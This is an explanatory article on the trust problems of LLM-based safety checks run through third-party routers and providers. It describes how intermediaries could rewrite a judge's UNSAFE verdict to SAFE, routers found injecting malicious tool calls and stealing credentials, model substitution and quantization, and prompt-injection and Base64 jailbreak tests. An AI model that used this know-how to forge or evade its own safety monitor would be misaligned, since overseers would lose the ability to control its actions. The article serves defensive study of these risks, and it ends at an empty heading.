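# Can an LLM Safety Check Be Trusted When Someone Else Runs the Model?

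## How an LLM safety check works and whom it trusts

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can classify text as well as write it. Many companies use this ability for LLM safety checks. In such a check, software sends a model a user's message, a draft answer or an action that a program is about to take, asks whether it is acceptable, and allows or blocks it based on the reply. The check's verdict is the label or score that the software acts on, such as "unsafe" or a probability of 0.83.

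The company that needs the verdict often does not run the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, attributes this to the accelerators, data and engineering capacity that models require and few organisations have. Instead, a provider runs the model, and the company with the safety check (the caller) sends requests to a network address (the endpoint). The caller receives a short piece of text from machines it cannot inspect and uses that text to decide what happens next.

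### One request, from prompt to action

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety check in enough detail to follow a single request through it. The system guards an LLM agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a shell, a file reader or an email client. SafeHarness must approve each tool call before it runs.

SafeHarness first uses fixed rules to give each tool call a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the tool's name, its arguments and the file paths involved. A call that would drop a database, for example, scores 0.95. SafeHarness allows calls that score below 0.3, blocks those that score 0.7 or above, and sends the rest to a remote language model that acts as judge. When it has recently recorded many violations, it also sends the judge the calls that the rules alone would have approved, so it relies on the remote model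 most when it is under attack.

SafeHarness assembles two pieces of text for the judge. The first, the policy prompt, contains the standing instructions that the model is a safety guardrail and must answer with exactly one of the words SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE, then give a brief reason on a new line. The second describes the case, with the tool's name and arguments, up to 500 characters of context and, where they exist, the agent's last five reasoning steps. In the experiments, both pieces went to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to a provider's servers.

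The reply is free text, and code on the caller's side turns it into a verdict. The code reads the first line, ignores capitalisation and takes whichever of SAFE, UNSAFE or UNCERTAIN appears first. SAFE becomes a risk score of 0.15 and the tool call proceeds. UNSAFE becomes 0.85 and the call stops; SafeHarness also further restricts which tools the agent may use afterwards. UNCERTAIN becomes 0.55, and SafeHarness then asks the judge whether the call came from legitimate user intent or from instructions that an attacker planted. If the answer is INJECTION, SafeHarness blocks the call and restores the agent's environment to its last checkpoint. If it is LEGITIMATE, the call runs.

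The scores are constants in the caller's code, so they carry no more information than the word that triggered them. The judge's stated reason does not affect the decision. The parsing rule is a little fragile because UNSAFE contains SAFE. Taking the leftmost match distinguishes the two, since UNSAFE starts two characters before the SAFE inside it, but a first line that read "not safe" would count as SAFE.

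### Who controls each step

The caller controls the two ends of this process and nothing in the middle.

| Step | Who controls it | What the caller can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Write the policy prompt and assemble the input | Caller | Everything |
| Carry the request to the provider | Router, if the caller uses one | The address it connected to, but not what the router forwards |
| Load a model and run it | Provider, sometimes with a model from another developer | Nothing directly |
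| Return the reply | Provider, then the router | The text, the accompanying fields and the delay |
| Parse the reply and act on it | Caller | Everything |

Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). These give the caller more information than the text alone, but they come through the same endpoint. Zhou and colleagues place a trust boundary where the customer hands over data and receives claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used.

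A router is an intermediary that forwards callers' requests to a provider and relays the replies. Callers use routers to reach many providers through one address and one key, and sometimes because the price is lower or the model is unavailable in their region. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for each request a router authenticates the caller under the router's own credential, picks a provider account, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage. The caller only has to change the address in their software. New API, a ready-made template for running a router, has 1.25 million pulls (downloads), according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). That paper also cites a study of 428 routers, 9 of which inserted malicious tool calls.

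A caller loses sight of a request once it reaches a router, even an honest one. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routers, which they call relays, in *What the Middleman Delivers*. A reply usually names the model and gives a count of the tokens used. The router controls both, so the right model name in a reply is no evidence that the right model ran. When the researchers sent identical requests to the routers and to the official APIs, five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official count. Those routers may have added hidden text to the prompt or only inflated the count, and the caller can't tell which. The difference matters for a safety check because several thousand extra tokens are enough room for a second set of instructions. If a request passes through several intermediaries, the caller may be able to tell from the reply that something went wrong,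 but not who caused it.

Designers of safety checks tend to assume this part of the path is secure. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker can plant text in user inputs, tool outputs, tool descriptions and the conversation history, but cannot alter the model's weights (its learned parameters) or the code around the agent. Their software verifies a keyed signature on every tool description before it grants access to the tool. They describe no comparable check on the judge's reply, although a false SAFE can let through a call that a forged tool description triggered.

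### What an encrypted connection proves

Callers reach endpoints over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind web addresses that start with "https". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the TLS standard, announced the current text in July 2026. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* states its goal as a secure channel between two peers, in which the server always authenticates itself and the client may do so. On the web, a certificate ties the server's cryptographic key to a domain name. A caller with a valid TLS connection therefore knows that the server holds the key for that name and that nobody on the network in between has read or changed the traffic.

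This protection covers only a single connection. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures*, another IETF standard, that TLS cannot guarantee integrity from end to end when the path between a client and an application consists of several independent TLS connections, for instance when a gateway decrypts the traffic in front of the application. A router creates this situation because it ends the caller's connection, holds the request in plain text, and opens a second connection to the provider. It can change the instructions, pick another model or edit the reply even if both connections work perfectly. Xie and colleagues observe that the caller cannot tell from the outside whether a response is exactly what the provider sent or a substitute.

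Connecting directly to the provider means the caller no longer has to trust the router, but the caller must still trust the provider. The certificate identifies a domain, and through it a company, but it is valid whichever model the company has loaded, at whatever precision, and whatever text the company has put in front of the caller's prompt. If the provider decrypts requests at a gateway and passes them to separate machines, even the guarantee about the bytes ends at that gateway.

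### Service integrity and verdict integrity

Zhou and colleagues give a formal definition of what a customer of a hosted model is owed. They call it service integrity, and for every input $x$ in a workload $\mathcal{X}$ it requires

$$D(S(x), M^*(x)) \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad c(S,x) = \pi(\tau_S(x)).$$

Here $M^*$ is the model in the contract and $S$ is the function that actually serves the requests. Because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, $S(x)$ and $M^*(x)$ are probability distributions over complete outputs, including any reasoning hidden from the customer. The parties agree on $D$, a measure of distance between distributions. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for harmless numerical differences that arise when the provider processes requests in different batches or on different hardware. The second condition requires the bill $c$ to equal the published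 price $\pi$ for the number of tokens $\tau_S(x)$ that the service actually used.

A customer who sees only individual outputs cannot detect a violation of either condition. As an example of the first, suppose the model contracted for a safety check would answer UNSAFE to some message 97 times in 100, but the model behind the endpoint would do so 80 times in 100. Either model is likely to answer UNSAFE on a single call and could answer SAFE, so one answer doesn't show which model ran. Only 7 of the 120 studies in the survey address service integrity.

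A safety check needs a narrower property, verdict integrity, which means that the caller receives the verdict that the intended model, with the intended instructions, gave for the input the caller sent. The billing condition is irrelevant here, and the condition on distributions is not quite enough, because the software acts on each reply as it arrives.

- The model must receive the right input. If a router cut a dangerous argument out of a shell command before forwarding it, the judge could honestly answer SAFE about a command that nobody is going to run.
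- It must work under the right instructions, with nothing added or removed. One extra sentence to the effect that shell commands are routine in this project could tip the borderline cases.
- It must be the right model, and not a cheaper one under the same name.
- The reply must arrive unaltered. In SafeHarness a tiny edit would do, since deleting the first two letters of UNSAFE turns a score of 0.85 into 0.15 and a blocked call into an executed one.
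- The reply must be fresh, meaning that the model produced it for this request and nobody took it from storage.

Freshness is easy to overlook, partly because routers often store replies for legitimate reasons; Wu and colleagues list this among a router's normal operations. Suppose the intended model wrongly answers SAFE to a certain harmful message one time in twenty. If the model judges the message anew each time, someone who sends it twenty times gets it through once on average. If a router stores the first reply and reuses it, there is a 95% chance that the message never gets through and a 5% chance that it gets through every time. Each reply, taken alone, still has the distribution that service integrity requires, but the caller has lost the protection of repeated judgement. A stored reply may also predate a change to the model.

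Verdict integrity does not require the model to give the same verdict twice. Even without interference, two runs on the same borderline message can produce different verdicts, so a changed verdict is weak evidence of tampering.

### Wrong verdicts from the right model

A verdict can have full integrity and still be wrong. The right model, given the right input and instructions, may misjudge a message that is ambiguous or was written to mislead it. Zhou and colleagues treat resistance to such messages as a separate goal, behavioural integrity, and note that an LLM check can be fooled by the same tricks as the model it protects. Lin and colleagues concede that LLM judges may share systematic blind spots. In one set of their experiments, SafeHarness cut the share of tasks in which the agent acted unsafely from 51.18% to 28.74%. Their attacks did not alter the judge's replies, so tampering with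 those replies did not cause the remaining failures.

A caller can estimate in advance how often the check makes ordinary errors by running it on messages that people have already labelled, and can reduce those errors with a better model or a clearer policy prompt. Neither step helps if somebody rewrites the reply on its way back to the caller.

A hypothetical messaging service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its safety check catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones. On an ordinary day, it catches 950 harmful messages, misses 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms. The service therefore receives 10,940 flags, of which fewer than 9% are correct, and it learns of a missed message only if a user complains.

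These figures hold only for the model and policy prompt the service tested, and an endpoint can change them without breaking its contract. If $D$ is the total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes) and the tolerance is 0.02, chosen for illustration, the chance of an "unsafe" verdict may shift by up to two percentage points on every message. In the worst case, the service should expect 70 misses a day instead of 50 if the shift is towards "safe" on harmful messages, and 29,970 false alarms a day instead of 9,990 if it is towards "unsafe" on harmless ones.

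## Tampering between the provider and the caller, and signed replies

Even if an honest provider runs the right model, the caller may receive a verdict that the model never gave. An attacker can interfere through the setting that tells the caller's software where to send requests, the gateway software that the caller runs, or a router. Researchers have documented serious flaws or attacks in all three. The harm they recorded was mostly stolen credentials and, at routers, inserted malicious commands. Nobody has reported a false safety verdict from any of them, so that risk is an inference from what an attacker in each position can do.

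### A setting that points to another server

Software that calls a hosted model usually reads the endpoint's address from a setting, and anyone who can change that setting can choose which server answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had such a flaw before version 2.0.65. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe how they found it.

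A code repository can include a settings file that gives everyone on a project the same Claude Code configuration. That file could set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the address where Claude Code sends all its API traffic. When a user opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Donenfeld and Vanunu sent the traffic through a proxy and saw several requests leave before the user could answer, each with the user's full API key. To steal a key, an attacker only had to publish a repository whose settings file pointed to their own server and wait for someone to open it.

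Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025. Two months later, Anthropic fixed it by delaying all requests until the user confirms trust. In January 2026, Anthropic published it as CVE-2026-21852 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation, according to GCVE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026).

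In that record, NIST and GitHub both score the flaw mainly as a leak. NIST, the US standards institute, gives it 7.5 out of 10 and counts no effect on data integrity, while GitHub gives it 5.3 and counts a low one. But a server that receives a request can also answer it. If a safety check took its endpoint's address from a file that an attacker could edit, the attacker's server could reply SAFE to everything, over a valid TLS connection to the wrong domain. Anthropic's fix, as Donenfeld and Vanunu describe it, changes when the traffic starts, but a user who trusts a project without reading its settings may still accept the address in them.

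### Compromised gateway software

Many companies run their own router, called a gateway, which stores their keys for several providers. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) by Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product. On 24 March 2026, attackers who had obtained the maintainer's publishing credentials uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index where programmers get Python packages. The attackers did not change the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it there would not have revealed the attack.

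The malicious code ran whenever Python started on a machine with the package installed, even if no program there used LiteLLM. It sent API keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets to the attackers' server. According to Mozilla.ai, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that the poisoned release was live for less than an hour and said people noticed it only because a bug in the malware crashed a machine.

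Accounts of the incident disagree about its cause and about what kind of attack it was. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes it to dependency confusion, in which an attacker gets an installer to fetch the wrong package. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) and Mozilla.ai trace it to a stolen publishing token. Crosley also reports that *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a large-scale case of reply tampering, since the attackers' code could reach every tool call that passed through. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as malicious code in a package and distinguishes it from reply tampering. The known damage supports Luo and colleagues, because the attackers stole credentials and nobody has shown that they changed a reply. They could have changed replies,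 however, because a gateway handles every verdict in plain text before the application sees it.

Crosley also describes a later LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-84377, which the project published in August 2026. Any authenticated user of a LiteLLM gateway could put a new address in a request and make the gateway send the request, along with the gateway's own provider credentials, to that address. The documented harm is again the loss of keys. Because the address had to be in the attacker's own request, the flaw does not seem to have let one user redirect another user's safety checks.

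### Routers that rewrite replies

The best field evidence of altered replies comes from Liu and colleagues' study of 428 routers, mentioned earlier. They bought access to 28 paid routers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, working from the full paper, adds that most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and that the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The sample therefore represents the cheap end of the market.

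The researchers registered an account on each router and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had rewritten a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

One paid router and eight free ones injected code. Seventeen free routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. Two of the nine routers that injected code hid their behaviour. One started only after 50 requests, and the other acted only on Rust or Go projects in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. Liu and colleagues conclude that no fixed-length test can guarantee that a router is benign.

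Paying for access did not prevent tampering. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) tampered, compared with 2.0% of the free ones. Even in a random sample, one case in 28 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, and this sample was not random.

A caller who chooses an honest router can still be exposed to tampering, because routers often buy access from other routers. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected routers as decoys, and other people's services sent traffic through them. The decoys carried about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking anyone. The users had configured only the first router in the chain and could not see the decoy further along.

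For safety checks, the main gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show how often routers falsify verdicts. The researchers looked for malicious commands and packages, so a router that changed UNSAFE to SAFE would not have been among the nine. The motive also differs, because an attacker can gain from planting a command on almost any victim, while a false verdict helps only someone who wants a particular message or action to get past a particular check. The study does show that some operators rewrite replies for gain and take steps to hide it.

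### Defences that need no help from the provider

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a caller can install alone. A policy gate blocks shell commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A transparency log stores every request and reply for later investigation. The researchers generated the test data with their own scripts, and Crosley gives the results:

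| Defence | Rewritten commands caught | Swapped package names caught | Attacks behind a trigger caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Records only | Records only | Records only | None |

The gate's perfect score depends on the attacker not knowing about it. The gate missed every sample when the malicious file was on a permitted domain or when a harmless-looking command ran a script already on the machine. Anomaly screening did much worse under a stricter 1% limit on false alarms, catching 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

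Neither the gate nor the screening would protect a verdict, because both work by recognising commands that look dangerous, and a false SAFE looks exactly like a true one. The log is more useful, because a caller who keeps each input with its verdict can later check a sample against a trusted copy of the model, though by then the software has already acted. Xie and colleagues note that each of the three defences can be evaded, and propose running the router inside isolated hardware that its operator cannot read or change.

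### The response-path integrity gap

Luo and colleagues call the underlying weakness the response-path integrity gap. They write a model's reply as $r = (x, c)$, where $x$ is the text people read and $c$ is the part that software acts on, such as a tool call. The gap exists because the software doesn't check that the model produced $c$ before acting on it. Callers let a router read their traffic but never agreed to let it make changes.

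Luo and colleagues include labels and scores among the values a router could overwrite. A verdict is an especially easy target because it is often one word from a short list, and any other word on the list would also be valid. The caller cannot compare the verdict it receives with the original.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of tampering by altering single fields in the replies of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a router they ran themselves. Their main experiment used real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. The tampering left a hidden security flaw in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% in untouched runs. The patches passed the public tests in 51.7% of cases, so at most about half could have both passed and contained the flaw. On APPS, a set of smaller programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the planted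 weakness.

The tampering also worked on agents in roles other than coding. On Agent Security Bench, which tests agents in ten such roles, it redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because an attacker using prompt injection has to persuade the model, while one who controls the router does not.

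Detection was weak. A filter that looks for improbable text caught 30% of the altered replies on APPS and 9% on Django, even when allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. The other content filters tested caught between 0% and 9%. A statistical test that compares a batch of replies with those of a reference model flagged 54.2% of the tampered runs. These attacks changed whole lines of code, which give a detector far more to examine than a one-word verdict does.

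### How sign-c works

Since the caller can't recognise a false reply from its content, Luo and colleagues have the provider sign the true one. Their scheme, sign-c, borrows from DKIM, the signature that lets a receiving mail server detect whether a relay has altered an email. Sign-c adds a gateway in front of the model on the provider's side and a small program, the shim, beside the caller's agent. Each holds a private key that the router does not have.

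1. The shim signs the outgoing request, and the provider's gateway verifies that signature before it accepts the request.
2. When the model has answered, the gateway extracts the parts of the reply that determine what the agent will do: the tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped.
3. The gateway signs a short record that ties those parts to the request.
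4. The router forwards the reply and the signature.
5. The shim rebuilds the record from the request it sent and the reply it received. If the signature matches, the agent acts on the reply. Otherwise the shim discards it.

The signed record is

$$b = \langle s, t, H(\kappa(q)), H(\kappa(c)) \rangle.$$

Here $s$ identifies the session, $t$ is the turn within it, $q$ is the request and $c$ is the part of the reply that the agent acts on. The function $H$ is a cryptographic hash, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint, so a router that changes an argument also changes $H(\kappa(c))$ and makes the signature check fail.

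The function $\kappa$ converts the tool calls and the finish reason into one standard form before hashing. Honest routers often unpack a reply and write it out again with different spacing or field order, which would look like tampering if the provider signed the raw bytes. With $\kappa$, two replies that would make the agent do the same thing get the same fingerprint, even if their formatting differs.

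A router might also delete the signature to make it look as if the provider doesn't sign its replies. To prevent this, the shim is configured in advance with the routes that must carry signatures and the public key that verifies them. It can fetch this information directly from the provider's domain or ship with it built in, as browsers ship with a list of websites that require encryption. The router must not be able to supply or edit this information. The shim then treats a missing signature as a failure, so the router can pass the check only by forwarding the true reply. The router can still refuse to forward anything, but the caller will notice.

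Luo and colleagues installed sign-c on New API, the same router template as before, and report that it rejected every tampered reply. They measured a median overhead of 2.97 milliseconds on calls that took 17.8 seconds, or 0.0167%. A safety check that needs only a one-word reply finishes much sooner, but even if the whole call took 300 milliseconds, the same work would add only about 1%.

They also report no false rejections in 694 verified replies from AgentDojo, another test suite for agents, or among the untampered versions of their coding tasks. Their tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not replies that arrive in a stream of small pieces or routers that translate between providers' formats. Zero false rejections in 694 replies is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.43%. At that rate, the messaging service with 1,000,000 messages a day could discard about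 4,300 valid verdicts daily.

### Applying signed replies to a safety check

As published, sign-c would not protect the SafeHarness judge, because the judge gives its verdict as ordinary text, which sign-c does not sign. The signature would cover only an empty list of tool calls and a finish reason. If a router changed UNSAFE to SAFE, both would stay the same and the signature would still verify. A score that the caller computes from log probabilities would also be unprotected, because sign-c does not sign those either.

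One remedy is for the judge to give its verdict as the argument of a tool call. The verdict the caller uses is then in the signed fields, provided that the caller's code reads only that argument and ignores any text around it. The new format could change how the model judges borderline cases, so the caller would have to measure the judge's error rates again.

The provider could also sign the whole reply. Luo and colleagues decided against this because, in their tests, a signature that covered the text failed whenever a router reformatted the reply. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a partial solution, which puts the complete reply into a standard form before signing so that spacing and field order do not matter. It also lets a trusted router sign a receipt for any larger change it makes. For a one-word verdict that few routers have reason to edit, signing the whole reply looks like the better choice.

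The signature must also tie the verdict to the right request. Otherwise a router could save a signed SAFE and return it for a different message. In sign-c, the session, the turn and the fingerprint of the request prevent this. For a safety check, that fingerprint must cover the entire policy prompt and the entire case.

Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, explains why two safeguards are necessary. His draft requires a caller that wants to verify replies to attach a fresh random identifier to each request, which the provider copies into its signature. An old reply would then carry the wrong identifier. A router could still send the provider different text with the same identifier, so the provider also signs a fingerprint of the request it received. If the fingerprint doesn't match the request the caller sent, Flores tells the caller to report the mismatch but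 does not require it to reject the reply, since intermediaries often add instructions for legitimate reasons. A safety check should reject the reply, because changed instructions may have changed the verdict. The provider itself could still reuse a stored answer and sign it again with the fresh identifier.

Signatures also help when an endpoint is redirected, because the attacker's server has no valid key. This works only if the file that sets the address cannot also replace the expected key or turn off verification. Signatures are much less useful against compromised gateway software. If the gateway verifies the signature and passes only the verdict to the application, malicious code in the gateway can change the verdict after the check, so the program that acts on the verdict has to verify the signature itself. Even that might have failed against the LiteLLM malware, which ran in every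 Python program on a machine where the package was installed.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature identifies who vouches for a reply, but it doesn't prove that what they vouch for is true. If a provider runs a cheaper model and signs the reply under the expensive one's name, the signature still verifies. Luo and colleagues exclude dishonest providers from their threat model, and Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights ran or that there was no hidden prompt. The signature also verifies if a reseller serves another model and signs with its own key, as long as the caller has accepted that key.

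Some advocates of signing claim more than this. In *Sign Your Outputs*, meawoppl (2026) writes that a signed output proves a specific model produced it. Flores argues more cautiously that the signature provides lasting evidence that the provider made a claim it could otherwise deny. This could matter in a dispute if the caller later learns by other means that the claim was false. He also recommends that providers sign the name of a fixed version of the model, because a general name may cover several versions.

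### Who signs replies today

No major provider appears to sign its replies. Liu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the caller and the model. In March 2026, meawoppl had made the same complaint about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, arguing that all three already had the necessary infrastructure. Crosley, who revised his article in October 2026, still says providers have yet to ship signed replies. On OpenAI's community forum, one user's *Feature Request* calls on OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that relays cannot alter it. Another post there, *Feature request*, proposes a signature or a public link that would let anyone verify an output.

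EigenAI, a much smaller service, does sign its replies. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, each signature covers a network identifier, the model's name, the prompt and the output. None of these changes when a caller sends the same prompt to the same model again, so a stored reply would still verify. A safety check on EigenAI could prevent this by putting a random value in each prompt.

There is no agreed standard either. Flores's draft dates from August 2026, and the IETF lists its earlier version, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, as an individual submission outside any publication stream. Luo and colleagues suggest that providers put a signature in a single response header, which existing software would ignore. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues for introducing such protections in phases that each benefit adopters immediately, because a defence has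 to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers.

Until a provider signs, callers can rule out tampering by a router only by connecting to the provider directly.

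## How the model behind an endpoint changes

A direct connection removes the router, but the provider can still change what produces the verdict. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, write the claim that a provider makes about a hosted model as

$$C = (m, v, q, \phi, \mathcal{E}).$$

Here $m$ is the model family, $v$ the version, $q$ the numerical precision, $\phi$ the settings for generating and serving text, and $\mathcal{E}$ the behaviour of the API around the model. A caller usually specifies $m$ and sometimes $v$. The provider chooses most of the rest and can change it without changing the model name in the reply.

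### How a small change flips a verdict

Suppose a safety check blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more, where the score is the probability the model gives to "unsafe" rather than "safe". One message scores 0.52, so the check blocks it. After the provider makes a small change, the same message scores 0.47 and goes through.

The model has barely changed. Before it picks a word, a language model gives each candidate a raw number called a logit. With only two candidates, the probability of "unsafe" is

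$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". A score of 0.52 corresponds to $d = 0.08$ and a score of 0.47 to $d = -0.12$, so the difference moved by 0.20. The same shift would take a clearly harmful message from 0.98 to about 0.976, which no threshold near 0.5 would notice. If the shift were equal for every message, it would release exactly those that used to score between 0.50 and 0.55. A caller who stores scores can count how many messages lie in that band.

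If a check reads a word instead of a score, its sensitivity to a model change depends on the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature 1, the model would answer "unsafe" to this message 52 times in 100 before the change and 47 times after it. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 divides the logits in the formula by 0.1, which changes the figures to 69 and 23. At temperature 0, the model always picks the likelier word, so it would always answer "unsafe" before the change and never after it.

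Near-ties are common enough for auditors to use. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", for which a model has more than one equally likely first token, because the output for these inputs shifts most visibly when the model changes. They found such inputs easily for most of the endpoints they tried.

Scores also vary when nobody changes the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw the log probabilities fluctuate around an average. This noise comes from differences in batching and hardware. It can flip the verdict on a message that scores almost exactly 0.5, but it tends to average out over many messages, whereas a change to the model can push thousands of verdicts in the same direction.

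### Cheaper models and lower precision

Large models are expensive to run. Wu, Ying and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, an open-weight model that, according to its deployment guide, needs at least 16 high-end graphics processors in one common configuration. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a less suspicious reason for switching models. When the requested model is overloaded, the provider may send some requests to a variant with spare capacity.

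A provider can seriously weaken a safety check by substituting another model for only some requests. In the earlier example, the contracted model would call a message UNSAFE 97 times in 100 and the substitute would do so 80 times in 100. If the provider sends a fifth of requests to the substitute, the overall rate is $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.936$. Misses more than double, from 3% to 6.4%, although four in five replies still come from the contracted model.

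Quantization stores the same model's weights at lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory they need. Rounding changes each weight slightly, and these small errors pass through every layer and slightly change the logits. That is enough to move a borderline score across a threshold.

Reading the replies will not reveal that a model has been replaced with its 8-bit version. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the output of four models from the output of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training samples per version. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers are right about 98% of the time when the texts come from different models. However, this result concerns the style of long answers, and two models that write indistinguishable prose can still classify a message near the threshold differently.

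### Unofficial resellers

The most detailed evidence of substitution comes from a cheap and poorly documented part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", services that sell access to proprietary models through their own credentials, bypass regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send requests.

The researchers started with the public code of papers at two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used LLM APIs, 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers traced the addresses of those APIs through other code on GitHub and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Between September and December 2025, they audited three popular services in depth, testing eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in total.

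To identify the model behind each endpoint, the researchers used a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly. On test endpoints running known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so error alone is unlikely to explain the eleven mismatches.

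Some individual matches look doubtful, though. The tool matched what two of the services offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Yet the services' version scored only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly do so well. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size, scored 3.33% on the same problems in the researchers' own test. The tool may have named the wrong model, or the services may have used several models.

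In four of the eleven mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Even after such an upgrade, a safety check with a threshold tuned on GPT-5-mini would lose its calibration.

### Divergence, substitution and intent

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three claims about an endpoint. Divergence means that the endpoint does not reproduce the official results, whatever the reason. They speak of evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat the match as support, not proof. If the service sells the endpoint under a name other than the matched model's, they call this a deceptive model claim, but they say that it does not establish the operator's intent.

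Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched the advertised model on all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect, but could not confirm, that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. In the notation above, the services may have used the right $m$ with the wrong $\phi$. This result is especially relevant to safety checks because a multiple-choice answer, like a verdict, is one item from a short list. A judge that needs to reason about a disguised attack could lose much of its accuracy in the same way and still pass an identity test.

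The researchers also sent the endpoints harmful requests, disguised with four known attacks, and had another model score how harmful each answer was. In their summary, the scores ranged from about 0.23 points below the official value to nearly twice it.

| Model and attack | Test set | Official API | Shadow APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reversed text | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 on all three |
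| GPT-5-mini, Base64 encoding | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 on one service |
| GPT-5-mini, Base64 encoding | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 on the same service |

The last row is a fivefold increase, so "nearly twice" does not cover the whole range. But the increases are only 0.02 and 0.04, between very small scores, and the fall of about 0.23 is a much larger change in behaviour. A lower score is not necessarily an improvement, since a model that understands less of a disguised request will also give a less harmful answer. The tests measured whether a model helps with harmful requests, not whether it recognises them. Nobody has yet run a safety check's own prompt through these services and compared the verdicts.

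Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy across 24 endpoints from three services. They say this refutes the idea that expensive services are more faithful, but with so small a sample, it is safer to say that they found no support for it. One service, for example, charged the official price for the GPT-5 endpoint that matched GLM-4-9B, and about seven times the official price for a Gemini 2.0 Flash endpoint that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

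If an endpoint diverges from the model that was tested, the caller has enough reason to stop relying on the tested error rates, even if the provider didn't intend the change. The provider's intent matters if the caller wants a refund or goes to court.

### Established providers

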